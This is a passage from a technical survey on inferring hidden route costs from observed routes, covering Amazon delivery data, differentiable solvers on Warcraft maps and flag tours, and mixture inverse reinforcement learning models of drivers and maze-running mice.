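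The simulated planner had one fixed set of costs and a good solver, so the experiment shows how the method performs when its assumptions hold. Even then, learning was slower when all the costs started out equal than when they were initially set to distances.

### Results on Amazon's routes

With learned costs alone, the Delft team scored 0.0535 on the 3,072 test routes, which would have put them 11th among the 48 models that qualified for the final round. They then added fixed penalties based on the zone codes. A move between zones adds 1 if it changes the area, meaning any part of the code except the number after the point, and another 1 if it changes the region, meaning the part before the point. The third penalty is the sum of the differences between the corresponding numbers and letters in the two codes. The penalties therefore total 1 for going from A-2.2D to A-2.3D, 2 from A-2.3D to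 A-2.3C, and 5 from A-2.1B to A-3.2A.

With these penalties the score improved to 0.0302, which would have come second. This comparison slightly favors the method, because the competitors could not see the test routes, while the Delft team worked after the routes were released and checked the score after each pass through the training data.

In *Data-driven Vehicle Routing in Last Mile Delivery*, the third-placed team, Arslan and Abay (2021), extracted rules from the data and used only the zone codes to modify the graph before solving an ordinary tour problem.

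| Method | Learns edge costs | Uses patterns in the zone codes | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook and colleagues | No | Yes | 0.0248 |
| Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues, with penalties | Yes | Yes | 0.0302 |
| Arslan and Abay | No | Yes | 0.0391 |
| Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues, without penalties | Yes | No | 0.0535 |

Rules based on the codes alone did better than learned costs alone. The Delft team also switched to the improved algorithm when they added the penalties, so the penalties may not account for the whole gain from 0.0535 to 0.0302. But the penalties are very large compared with the learned costs. The starting costs are distances in degrees of latitude and longitude, and two zones a kilometre apart are about 0.01 degrees apart, so a penalty of 1 is about a hundred times the starting cost of travelling between them. In effect, the solver minimises the penalties first and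 mostly uses the learned costs to choose between zone orders with equal penalties.

Training on a fifth of the routes gave a score of 0.0334, and training on all of them improved it to 0.0302. The penalties were the same in both cases, so the improvement must come from the learned costs. Among the costs that changed during training, the average change was 28.6%.

The team reads a raised cost as a sign that drivers like an edge less than its length would suggest, but this works only for comparing edges. As in the four-city example, adding the same amount to every edge into a zone does not change any prediction, so the team cannot tell from the tours whether drivers dislike going there.

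### Drivers' preferences or Amazon's planning?

Even the comparisons between edges may not reflect drivers' preferences. Amazon had proposed a tour to each driver, and if the driver followed it, the method learned the costs that Amazon's software used to plan the tour.

Several observations suggest that Amazon strongly influenced the order in which drivers visited zones. Drivers have no obvious reason to care about the letters and numbers in a zone's code, yet the tours follow them closely. This could be due to geography, since neighbouring zones tend to have similar codes. It could also come from the warehouse. A University of Waterloo page about the data calls the codes "sort zone IDs", and Cook and colleagues note that zones within zones arise whenever parcels travel in containers, carts or bags. If a van's parcels are bagged by zone, it is convenient to finish one bag before opening the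 next, regardless of which roads the driver prefers. Cook and colleagues also think that the large-scale features of the tours are probably due to Amazon's algorithms, and the local adjustments to the drivers. If so, the Delft method learns the order of the zones, where Amazon had the most influence, and uses travel times to set the order within them, where drivers had more say.

Mesa, Montoya and colleagues (2024), in *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences*, suspect that predictions from past routes work well on Amazon's data because planning software helped shape those routes. They expect much worse results at companies that plan without it. In one of their examples, the fastest tour that finishes each zone before starting the next takes 172 minutes, while the tour in the data takes 177. They suggest that someone may have found the slower tour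 safer or easier. They call it a driver's route in one place and a route planned by Amazon in another, and the data don't show which it was.

Amazon, however, says that drivers frequently deviate from the computed routes. Wu, Song and colleagues (2022), who work at Amazon Web Services, report the same and attribute it partly to unexpected problems on the road. The drivers' tours also take 12.9% more travel time than the fastest possible ones, and the habit of finishing each zone before starting the next would by itself add only 3.5%. But software that plans around parcel sorting or van loading could also produce slower tours, so the drivers may not be the cause of the remaining gap.

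The drivers' returns to earlier zones may be better evidence. Consecutive stops have the same zone code about 85% of the time. With 148 stops in about 20 zones, a driver who never returned to a zone would reach about 87%. Returns are therefore uncommon, but they occur even on routes without a failed delivery. One driver went from B-12.3G to B-12.2G and then back to B-12.3G. A plan that finished each zone before starting the next would not include such a move, so some of these returns may be the drivers' own decisions. The Delft method removes these returns when it turns each route into a tour of zones.

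Cook and colleagues point out that separating the two influences would require the tours Amazon proposed to the drivers, which the company has not disclosed. An analyst with both the proposed and the driven version of each route could learn from the changes drivers made, instead of from routes they may have just accepted.

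## Game maps and country flags: training a neural network through a route solver

The Amazon method learns a separate cost for each pair of zones, so it can't estimate costs for a zone that appears in no training route. A robot that receives an aerial photograph of new terrain needs costs for edges that nobody has ever used. A neural network, a function with many adjustable weights, can compute a cost for every edge from the photograph, and a solver then finds the lowest-cost route. The training data pair each picture with its best route but don't include the costs, so training has to find weights that produce costs that lead the solver to the right routes.

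### A gradient of zero

Networks normally learn by gradient descent. A program works out how the error would change if each weight increased slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error.

This fails when the network's output goes through a solver. If the error is the number of edges that differ between the predicted and correct routes, it changes only in jumps, like the predictability loss in the previous section. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and doesn't exist where two routes tie for the lowest cost.

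### Interpolating between two solver calls

In *Differentiation of Blackbox Combinatorial Solvers* (2019), Vlastelica, Paulus and colleagues get a useful gradient by calling the same solver a second time. When the error is the number of edges that differ between the predicted and correct routes, they lower the cost of each edge on the correct route by λ, raise the cost of every other edge by λ, and solve again. The gradient is the new route vector minus the old one, divided by λ.

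Suppose the network predicts the prior costs of the five-edge example, so the solver returns s-b-t, but the correct route is s-a-t. With λ = 1, the adjusted costs are (2, 3, 3, 4, 3), and the solver returns s-a-t. The gradient is 1 for s→a and a→t, −1 for s→b and b→t, and 0 for a→b. A step of size 0.5 against this gradient gives costs of (2.5, 3.5, 2.5, 3.5, 2), the same tie that least squares produced. In practice, the step changes the network's weights, which then changes the costs.

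Vlastelica and colleagues prove that this is the exact gradient of a different error function, which replaces each jump with a slope. In the example with λ = 1, the new error is the amount by which s-a-t costs more than s-b-t, up to a maximum of 4. It equals 2 at the prior costs. A larger λ widens the slope but moves the function further from the true error. If λ were below 0.5, the second call would return s-b-t again and the gradient would be zero. The team used λ = 20 in both route experiments and found that the exact value mattered little.

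The Amazon method adjusts the costs in the opposite direction, making the observed route more expensive so that the learned costs must favor it by a margin. In the method described here, the gradient becomes zero as soon as the solver returns the correct route, so training can stop when that route is only slightly cheaper than an alternative.

### Warcraft maps

The first experiment used 10,000 random maps built from terrain tiles in the strategy game Warcraft II. Each type of terrain has a fixed cost between 0.8 and 9.2, which the network never receives. Each map's label is the lowest-cost path from the top left corner to the bottom right. The network consists of the first layers of ResNet18, a standard image-recognition model, and outputs one cost per tile for Dijkstra's algorithm. For comparison, the team trained a complete ResNet18 to output the path directly. The table shows how often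 each method found a lowest-cost path on new maps.

| Tiles per side | Network with solver | Network alone |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 96.0% | 23.0% |
| 18 | 94.4% | 0.7% |
| 24 | 94.4% | 0.0% |
| 30 | 94.0% | 0.0% |

The network without a solver got at least 95% of the training paths right at every size, so it had mostly memorised them.

*Combinatorial Optimization Augmented Machine Learning* (2026) describes this test as a standard reference for the field, but the test is easy in an important respect. *Differentiating Through Integer Linear Programs with Quadratic Regularization and Davis-Yin Splitting* (2023) points out that the tile costs take only a few well-separated values, so a rough estimate is often good enough. The same terrain also appears on many maps, so thousands of routes constrain the same few costs.

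### Capitals known only by their flags

In the second experiment, the input is a set of country flags and the label is the shortest tour of the countries' capitals. The network turns each flag into a point on a globe, and a travelling-salesman solver uses the distances between the points as costs. The training data doesn't include the capitals' locations. The 10,000 training examples draw on the same 100 flags, and the test uses new combinations of them.

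| Flags in the tour | Correct tours, with solver | Correct tours, network alone | Average error in location |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.2% | 1.9% | 69 km |
| 10 | 98.7% | 0.0% | 19 km |
| 20 | 98.4% | 0.0% | 11 km |
| 40 | 96.7% | 0.0% | 58 km |

Vlastelica and colleagues measured the location errors after rotating or reflecting the learned globe to fit the real one, since neither operation changes the distances between points.

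This recovery of hidden costs depends on the assumption that they are distances between points on a globe of fixed size. A hundred capitals have 4,950 distances between them, but two coordinates per capital determine them all. In the four-city example, adding the same amount to every road at one city changed no prediction. The assumption rules out most changes of that kind. It is true for this puzzle, but a delivery driver's private costs need not correspond to positions on any map.

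Even so, training could get stuck with all the capitals crowded into a small area, where the globe is almost flat. The team added a temporary term that pushed them apart.

They also tried OR-Tools, the approximate solver from the Amazon study. With 40 flags, the network and OR-Tools together produced the correct tour 15.1% of the time. OR-Tools scored only 15.2% when given the true locations, so the weak solver lowered the score without harming what the network learned.

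### A solver with noisy costs

*Learning with Differentiable Perturbed Optimizers* (Berthet, Blondel and colleagues, 2020) adds random noise to the costs before calling the solver and averages the routes it returns. A small change in a cost slightly changes how often each route has the lowest total cost, so the average route changes smoothly.

If each edge's prior cost in the five-edge graph receives independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, the solver returns s-b-t 82.5% of the time, s-a-t 15.2% and s-a-b-t 2.3%. In the usual edge order, the average route vector is (0.175, 0.152, 0.825, 0.848, 0.023).

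These percentages are close to those of the maximum-entropy model, but the two models treat overlapping routes differently. Because the noise is applied to edges, two routes that share most of their edges also share most of their noise. They therefore behave more like a single option, as they do in the slower versions of the recursive logit.

### Deriving the Fenchel-Young loss

Berthet and colleagues combine the noisy solver with a measure of misfit called the Fenchel-Young loss. For an observed route x̂ and costs c, it is

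loss(c) = ⟨c, x̂⟩ − E[min over x in X of ⟨c + εZ, x⟩],

where Z is noise with an average of zero, ε sets its size, and E stands for the average over the noise. In words, it is the cost of the observed route minus the expected cheapest cost under noise. (The general definition has another term, but it depends only on x̂ and so doesn't affect training.)

The loss is never negative. For any draw of the noise, the cheapest route costs no more than x̂, and the average cost of x̂ is ⟨c, x̂⟩ because the noise averages to zero.

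To find the gradient, fix one draw and raise the cost of one edge by a tiny amount. The cheapest cost rises by the same amount if the cheapest route uses that edge, and otherwise stays the same. The derivative of the cheapest cost is therefore the route vector of the cheapest route. The derivative of ⟨c, x̂⟩ is x̂. Averaging over the noise gives

gradient = x̂ − average perturbed route.

The loss is also convex in c, because the lowest route cost is a minimum of linear functions. However, the loss is usually not convex in the weights of a network that produces the costs.

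In the example, s-a-t costs 7 and the expected lowest cost is 4.82, so the loss is 2.18. One step of size 1 changes the costs to (2.175, 3.152, 2.825, 3.848, 2.023), each within 0.04 of the corresponding cost after the maximum-entropy step. With these costs, the solver returns s-a-t.

Without noise, this would be the plain suboptimality loss, which is zero when all costs are zero. With noise, all-zero costs have a loss of 1.09, because the solver finds routes that the noise happens to make low-cost. At the costs that the Amazon method reached after three steps, where s-a-t costs 4 less than the next-best route, the loss is only about 0.02. The noise thus serves much the same purpose as the margin. As in the maximum-entropy model, the scale of the costs is meaningful only relative to the noise, and the data still can't rule out potential shifts.

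One noisy solver call per training example is enough to train the network. The route it returns is a random estimate of the average route, but it is correct on average, and the errors tend to cancel over many examples. *Newton Losses* (2024) confirms that accuracy on the Warcraft maps hardly depends on the number of calls. It also uses the curvature of the loss, which improves the results by more than 2%.

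### Comparing results on the maps

Berthet and colleagues trained the same network as Vlastelica and colleagues on the 12-by-12 maps, with one noisy solver call per example. The network predicted paths on new maps accurately after only a few passes through the training data.

Later comparisons often count only paths that exactly match the label, rather than all paths of optimal cost. By that measure, the interpolation method scores 86.6% in *Learning with Differentiable Algorithms* (2022), down from its original 96.0%, because a different path with the same cost now counts as wrong. *Learning with Algorithmic Supervision via Continuous Relaxations* (2021) reports 88.4% for a smoothed version of the Bellman–Ford shortest-path algorithm and a higher score for the noisy solver. The smoothed algorithm's paths cost on average only 0.014% more than the best ones, so most of its mismatches add little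 or no cost.

### Smoothing every shortest path at once

The interpolation and noise methods need at least one solver call for every observed route, so thirty routes on one map need thirty calls. Lahoud, Schaffernicht and Stork (2024), in *DataSP*, avoid this by smoothing the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, which finds the shortest distances between all pairs of nodes in a single run. The original algorithm goes through the nodes one at a time and checks, for each pair, whether a detour through that node is shorter than the best path so far. If the best path costs u and the detour costs v, it keeps the minimum. DataSP replaces the minimum with

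−(1/β) log(e^(−βu) + e^(−βv)),

which is slightly smaller and changes smoothly with both costs. As β grows, the result approaches the true minimum.

For each pair of nodes, DataSP also computes how likely each other node is to be the highest-numbered intermediate node on a path between them. If we number the nodes of the five-edge graph in the order s, a, b, t and set β = 1, the highest-numbered intermediate node between s and t is b with probability 0.886 and a with probability 0.114. Training compares these probabilities with the corresponding frequencies in the observed routes, and takes no more computation for a thousand routes on a map than for one. Lahoud and colleagues prove that paths sampled from these probabilities follow the maximum-entropy distribution.

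They tested DataSP against the interpolation method on 18-by-18 Warcraft maps. The table shows the share of predicted paths with optimal cost.

| Training data | Interpolation | DataSP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 maps, one optimal path each | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| 350 maps, 30 optimal paths each | 82.4% | 92.2% |
| 350 maps, 30 paths each, computed from noisy costs | 24.1% | 51.0% |

The last row is the most relevant to real travellers, who rarely choose perfect routes. Both methods do much worse there, but the performance of the interpolation method, which was designed for optimal examples, drops more.

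Lahoud and colleagues then used taxi records from central San Francisco, on a graph with 355 nodes. DataSP matched 21.5% of routes exactly, compared with 15.9% for interpolation and 13.5% for straight-line distance. A network that predicted the edges directly matched 10.7%, partly because its edges didn't always form a connected route.

DataSP's main drawback is that its running time grows with the cube of the number of nodes. Lahoud and colleagues therefore leave out a random selection of nodes at each step and update the costs between the rest. On a synthetic graph of 100 nodes, keeping 30 cut memory use to 2.7% of the original, but the average overlap between predicted and observed routes fell from 67.7% to 62.3%. Zhao and colleagues smooth only the choice among a list of precomputed candidate routes, rather than the whole graph.

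### Aiming for the explaining set

For tours and delivery routes, even one solver call per example can be too slow. In *CaVE*, Tang and Khalil (2023) train the network to predict costs inside the explaining set of the correct route. This set is a cone, so they measure the angle between the predicted costs and the nearest point of the cone, and adjust the network's weights to reduce this angle. In the five-edge example, the nearest point to the prior costs is again (2.5, 3.5, 2.5, 3.5, 2), at an angle of about 9 degrees.

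Finding the nearest point is a quadratic program, like Burton and Toint's, and is much easier than finding a tour. For tours, Tang and Khalil take a looser problem and use only those of its constraints that hold with equality at the correct tour. This leaves out some costs that would also make the tour optimal, as do the looser descriptions in the section on single tours.

Aiming for the nearest point also causes a problem, because that point is on the surface of the cone and the gradient fades as the prediction approaches it. CaVE+, the better version, stops the quadratic solver after three iterations, which leaves the target point inside the cone.

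Tang and Khalil tested the method on simulated problems in which a linear model predicted costs that depended on the inputs in a complicated way. The table shows training time and regret, which is the extra true cost of the predicted route as a percentage of the best route's cost. SPO+ penalises an approximation of regret.

| Method | Training labels | Tours of 50 cities | Deliveries to 20 customers |
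|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | True costs | 52.6%, 1 s | 19.5%, 2 s |
| SPO+ | True costs | 10.3%, 1,191 s | 8.8%, 2,205 s |
| Noisy solver | Best route | 9.0%, 1,456 s | 8.1%, 6,198 s |
| CaVE+ | Best route | 8.6%, 574 s | 7.9%, 128 s |

With 30 customers, CaVE+ trained in about five minutes, while the two methods that call the solver would have needed at least 100 hours.

### Labels that contain the costs

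Regression and SPO+ don't solve the inverse problem, because they require the true costs during training. A company that wants to predict tomorrow's travel times can train on its records of past ones, but no such records exist for a driver's private preferences. On the Warcraft maps, *DePICT* (2026) also fits its cost model to known costs, the benchmark's own terrain costs, so its results are not evidence about learning from routes.

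The regression results also show that better routes don't imply better costs. Least-squares regression comes as close to the true costs on the training data as any linear model can, yet its tours are by far the worst. A linear model must make errors in these tests, and training on routes favors errors that don't change the chosen route. That is good for a planner, but a problem for anyone who wants to interpret the costs.

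Researchers now also use these methods to model real drivers' choices. *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026) trains a network to predict the average and variance of the cost drivers perceive for each road. It draws a cost from this distribution, keeps it positive with an exponential function, and passes it to a shortest-path solver. A later section covers a model by Lahoud and colleagues that uses the Fenchel-Young loss to find different costs for different travellers.

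### Predicting routes without costs

Newer models can find routes without a solver, which ResNet18 failed to do on its own. In *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an image-generating model on pictures of terrain with the next move of the best route marked. The model doesn't receive the terrain costs or search ahead. It predicts one move at a time and finds the cheapest route on 87.5% of new maps, whereas the route with the fewest steps is cheapest on 59.2%. When a band of expensive terrain lies in the way, the model correctly chooses between crossing it and going round it 85.0% of the time.

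Direct prediction doesn't guarantee that the output is a connected route. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) solves this by adding a final layer that adjusts the network's output until it satisfies the rules for a path. On 30-by-30 Warcraft maps, all of its paths are valid, while earlier approximate methods produce valid paths less than 7% of the time. A valid path may still have a high total cost.

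If a model outputs only a route and not the costs, it is hard to tell why a prediction is wrong. When Razlighi and colleagues gave every tile the same cost, their image model found the best route on 88.8% of ordinary test maps but only 47.0% of those with longer paths. Since all tiles cost the same, the errors must come from poor route-finding. On mixed terrain, a wrong route could come from misjudged costs or poor route-finding. A model that outputs costs lets us check them separately and leave the search to Dijkstra's algorithm, which works for paths of any length.

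An analyst with a cost for every edge can also predict routes after changes that the training data don't contain. If a bridge closes or a road gets a €2 toll, the analyst can change that edge's cost and solve again, provided that the costs are right and on a known scale. A model that only predicts moves would need examples of closures and tolls.

An analyst may still be able to recover costs from such a model by observing its choices. The analyst could give it maps with wider and wider bands of high-cost terrain and note when its route first goes around the band instead of across it. Each choice gives an inequality between the costs of two routes, as a driver's choice does.

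## Mice in a maze: costs that differ between individuals and over time

The methods described so far fit one set of costs to everyone and treat differences between travellers as noise or error. This goes wrong when travellers want different things. Suppose four drivers each pass five forks in a row. At each fork, they can take either a northern or a southern road to the next one. The first driver takes the northern road all five times, the second takes it four times, the third once and the fourth never.

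The four drivers together took the northern road on 10 of their 20 trips. A maximum-entropy model that assumes the same cost difference at every fork therefore assigns the two roads equal costs. It predicts that 62.5% of drivers will take the northern road on two or three of their five trips, but none of the four did. The fitted costs describe a driver with no preference, although two of the drivers avoid the south and the other two avoid the north.

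### Hidden types

A mixture model assumes that there are K types of traveller, each with its own costs, and that every route comes from one of them. The type is a latent variable, z, which the analyst can't observe. If we knew each traveller's type, we could fit the costs of each type separately. Because we don't, expectation-maximisation (EM) starts from a guess at the costs and alternates between two steps. It uses Bayes' theorem to calculate how likely each traveller is to belong to each type, then refits the costs using those probabilities.

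Suppose the four drivers come from two equally common types. As a first guess, type 1 takes the northern road with probability 0.6 at each fork, and type 2 with probability 0.4. In the maximum-entropy model, the southern road's cost is then log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher than the northern road's for type 1, and 0.41 lower for type 2.

The expectation step estimates each driver's type. A type 1 driver would take the first driver's route with probability 0.6⁵ = 0.078, and a type 2 driver would take it with probability 0.4⁵ = 0.010. The first driver therefore belongs to type 1 with probability 0.078/(0.078 + 0.010) = 0.88.

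| Driver | Northern roads taken | Probability of type 1 | Northern choices counted for type 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.884 | 4.42 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.771 | 3.09 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.229 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.116 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 2.000 | 7.73 |

The maximisation step refits the costs of each type, weighting each route by these probabilities. Type 1 receives the equivalent of two routes, or ten choices, of which 7.73 are northern. Its probability of going north rises from 0.6 to 0.77, and the extra cost of the southern road rises from 0.41 to 1.23. Type 2 changes by the same amount in the other direction. After a few more rounds, the two types' probabilities of going north settle near 0.9 and 0.1, with a cost difference of about 2.2. A mouse of either type then has only an 8% chance of taking two or three northern roads.

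A round of EM never makes the observed routes less probable, but the method can get stuck. If both types start at 0.5, every driver is equally likely to belong to either, and nothing changes, so analysts try several random starting points. The routes also need to contain enough choices. If each driver had passed only one fork, two drivers going north and two going south would look just like four drivers choosing at random.

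### Experts with different aims

*Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) combined EM with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Its maximisation step solves one IRL problem for each type, weighting the routes as above.

In one test, two simulated experts crossed a five-by-five grid with puddles in the middle. One avoided the puddles and the other ignored them. From 12 unlabelled routes, the method separated the two experts correctly. One route by the expert who ignored puddles was ambiguous, and EM assigned a probability of 0.3 that it came from the other expert.

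In another test, a person drove in a highway simulator in four styles, which differed in whether the driver avoided collisions and whether they minded leaving the road. The task was to learn one style from a short new drive. Using the types found in earlier drives worked better than ignoring those drives or pooling them as if they came from a single expert.

Averaging can still be right when the aim is to act on someone's behalf. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues show that a learner who is unsure of the person's type gets the best expected result by planning with the average of the types' rewards, weighted by each type's probability, even if no expert has those average rewards. Averaging requires the rewards of different types to be on a common scale, which can't be determined from the routes alone.

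According to *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), researchers have since used EM clustering outside driving, to group students by how they behave while learning.

### Changing goals along the way

A traveller can also change goals during a trip. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* (Nguyen, Low and Jaillet, 2015) gives the example of a driver who plans to take the highway to lunch, then takes another road because an electronic toll has just come into effect.

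In the model, each step of a route has its own hidden type, and the probability of switching types can depend on the place. Suppose a driver at the five forks goes north three times and then south twice. With the fitted probabilities of going north, 0.9 for type 1 and 0.1 for type 2, this route fits neither type well. If drivers switch type with probability 0.1 between forks, then given this route, a single switch after the third fork is nine times as likely as staying type 1 throughout. EM still works, but the expectation step now has to use the whole route to estimate the type at each step.

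Nguyen and colleagues tested the model on 59 taxi trips in Singapore with the same origin and destination, on a network of 193 road segments. The model gave the trips a higher probability than a model with one type per trip did. It learned two types of driver, one that drove directly to the destination and one that made detours along particular roads. Drivers of the second type tended to remain that type at low speed and switch to the first at high speed, while drivers of the first type rarely switched at any speed.

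In the reviews published by NIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, one referee suspected that the single-reward model did badly only because it had too few features. Nguyen and colleagues agreed that adding features can sometimes make one reward sufficient. Another referee asked why speed wasn't simply part of the reward. The researchers replied that drivers learn how fast a road is only when they reach it, so they can't plan with that information.

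### Thirsty mice in a labyrinth

Animals can't tell us their goals, so neuroscientists use these methods to infer them. Much of this work uses recordings from *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). Mice moved freely in the dark through a maze with 127 nodes during seven-hour sessions, making about 2,000 decisions an hour. One group of ten mice was thirsty and could drink at a port at the end of one corridor, at most once every 90 seconds. The other group of ten was not thirsty and had no port.

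The maze branches like a tree, so only one direct path joins any two places. A mouse's route therefore shows where it wants to go, not which of several paths it prefers. For this reason, the studies attach rewards to nodes. Rewarding a node is equivalent to lowering the cost of every edge that leads into it. The studies also give future rewards less weight, so a mouse can't collect an unlimited total by going back and forth.

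Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, assume that the reward changes smoothly. Their model contains a few goal maps, each of which assigns a fixed reward to every node. At time t, the reward at node s is

r(s, t) = α₁(t) × u₁(s) + … + α_K(t) × u_K(s),

where u₁ to u_K are the maps and α₁ to α_K are their weights. A penalty discourages the weights from changing much between one second and the next. For a trip of 20 seconds, two maps and their weights take 294 numbers, compared with 2,540 for a separate reward at every node in every second. The fitting procedure alternates between the maps and the weights.

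Ashwood and colleagues first used a clustering algorithm to select trips of similar shape, 200 from the thirsty mice and 207 from the others. They fitted the model to 80% of the trips in each group and tested it on the rest.

For the thirsty mice, one map had a high reward at the water port and the other had a high reward at the entrance, which served as home. The water map had a high weight at the start of a trip, and after about six seconds home became more rewarding than water. For the other mice, the model found a home map and an "explore" map. The explore map gave rewards in many parts of the maze but made home unattractive. As expected, the port's location had no special value for these mice. In both groups, the model predicted the test trips far better than two maximum-entropy models with a fixed reward.

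### Abrupt switches and memory

Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, argue that animals switch between goals abruptly. Their model, in which the next goal depends only on the current one, predicted the moves of mice in the labyrinth better than the smooth model did. But their method already did better in a simulated grid when they limited it to one fixed reward, so some of its advantage comes from how it solves the IRL problem, and the mouse result is not clear evidence for abrupt switching. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) again uses weights that vary over time and applies them to mice in a maze.

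The selected trips in these studies were only about 20 steps long. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead cut the thirsty mice's recordings into 238 sequences of 500 steps, without selecting similar trips. In their model, SWIRL, the chance of switching goals depends on where the mouse is, and the reward can depend on where it has just been. For example, a mouse may want to reach the port but not stay there.

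SWIRL found three goals, which Ke and colleagues call water, home and explore. Its input did not include the locations of the port or the entrance, yet visits to the port usually came near the end of a water segment, and visits to the entrance at the end of a home segment. In explore mode, a mouse at the port had a reward of 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying, which makes sense when no more water will come for 90 seconds.

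On test sequences, SWIRL did better than a model with a single reward and versions of itself without the location or memory effects. Those simpler versions switched goals rapidly and produced water segments in which the mouse never visited the port. Ke and colleagues also simulated an agent that had known rewards and could drink only once per visit, and only the full model recovered those rewards accurately.

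In another experiment, they applied SWIRL to mice in an empty arena, treating actions such as sniffing and grooming as the nodes of a graph. They then compared the learned rewards with measurements of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward, which is a rare check against something other than behaviour. The correlations were 0.40 and 0.48 for two of the five types, but between 0.04 and 0.27 for the other three.

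### How many types?

The analyst usually has to choose K, the number of reward functions. If K is too large, some of them are often duplicates. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues allowed five types for their two puddle experts and obtained two distinct behaviours and three copies. Two of the three rewards inferred for Singapore taxis were similar. A third map for the thirsty mice repeated the water map, and a fourth type in SWIRL split "explore" into two similar versions.

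Testing the model on new routes guards against types that fit only the training data, but it may not make clear how many types to use. In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) use a small neural network to estimate the mouse's current goal from its earlier moves, so they don't have to decide in advance how far back its memory goes. Their scores for the labyrinth keep improving as they add types.

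| Types | Test log-likelihood | Gain from the last type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.871 | – |
| 2 | −0.760 | 0.110 |
| 3 | −0.646 | 0.114 |
| 4 | −0.587 | 0.059 |
| 5 | −0.546 | 0.041 |
| 6 | −0.521 | 0.024 |

Sheng and colleagues say the score plateaus from four types onwards, although it is still rising at six. They chose three because the maze has two obvious goals, water and home, and exploration accounts for much of the rest. In recordings of a robot arm, they found that the segments became too short to name with five or more types.

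With three types, the reported score is −0.65, better than SWIRL's −0.73. However, the network that computes the type probabilities receives the mouse's current move as part of its input at each step. If the test score uses these probabilities, the network can give a high probability to whichever type best fits that move, which would inflate the score more as the number of types grows.

Other methods infer K, the number of types, from the data, as in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). An older approach uses a Dirichlet process, a probability distribution that allows any number of types. Zhu and colleagues warn that it often creates redundant types and switches rapidly among them. They prefer to let researchers choose K based on how finely they need to distinguish types.

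### Different goals or a wrong model of planning?

An extra type improves the fit whenever the model is consistently wrong, even if the animal's goals never change. The home map of the thirsty mice may be an example. Ashwood and colleagues attribute the shift from water to home to satiation and fatigue. But a mouse that has just drunk gets no more water from the port for 90 seconds, so it has a reason to leave even if it is still thirsty. A model that recorded the time since the last drink might explain part of the shift with a fixed reward for water.

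Exploration is harder to interpret because the models assume that a mouse plans with a correct map of the maze. A mouse that has not yet found the water has to search, and its route may look like that of a mouse that enjoys exploring. Ke and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that the mice learned direct routes to the port within the first hour. But SWIRL fitted the data even better when rewards could depend on the last three or four places instead of two, and Ke and colleagues suggest that the mice may not know the whole maze.

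*Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus* (Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues, 2026) found that mice in another labyrinth solved a complex route after a few rewards. Modelling in the paper suggests that much of the learning happened before the first reward, while the mice were working out the maze's layout. This supports the assumption for experienced mice. It also means that exploring can help a mouse find water later, so an "explore" type need not be a separate desire.

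Types can also reflect habits or chance. In *Early Failures Benefit Subsequent Task Performance*, 14 mice navigated a maze with several correct routes. When barriers forced detours, individual mice settled on different ones and kept to them. A mixture model could assign these mice different costs, although each may have just stuck with the first good route it found. *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice* reports that mice fleeing to a shelter preferred the shortest route but didn't always take it. Possible reasons include imperfect knowledge of the arena, noise in the animal's decisions and the advantage of being unpredictable to predators.

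Experiments can separate some of these explanations by changing the maze. In *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments*, eight mice learned four mazes in turn. The researchers designed one maze so that heading straight towards the goal and using knowledge of the layout would lead to different moves as often as possible. The mice took fewer unnecessary steps as they gained experience, especially in that maze. Their goal was always a reward at a signalled location, so attributing the early detours to a different goal would confuse learning with a change in what the mice wanted.

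## Ships, taxis and benchmark tours: a latent space of costs

The mixture models in the previous section sort travellers into a few types, but preferences can also differ by degree. One captain may slightly dislike narrow water, while another goes a long way round to avoid it. At the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Lahoud and colleagues presented IO-LVM (inverse optimization latent variable model), which replaces the types with a continuous latent space. Each point in this space represents a complete list of edge costs. The model learns the space from unlabelled routes and assigns each route a position in it.

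### Variational autoencoders

IO-LVM is a modified variational autoencoder, a type of neural network that Kingma and Welling described in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). In an autoencoder, an encoder summarises an example, such as a photograph of a face, in a few numbers, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation of the example from them. Decoding other numbers produces new examples. Doersch's *Tutorial on Variational Autoencoders* (2016) lists handwritten digits, faces and house numbers among the early uses.

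For each latent number, the encoder of a variational autoencoder gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ instead of a single value. The program draws z = μ + σ × (standard normal noise) and passes it to the decoder. The decoder has to rebuild the same example from slightly different draws, so neighbouring points come to stand for similar examples. Training minimises

reconstruction error + β × divergence from the prior.

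The prior is a fixed distribution for z, usually normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For one latent number, the divergence is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²). This is 0 when μ = 0 and σ = 1, and 3.8 when μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, so the penalty grows as the encoder records an example more precisely. The number β sets the weight of the penalty. If β is too large, the encoder gives every example the same summary.

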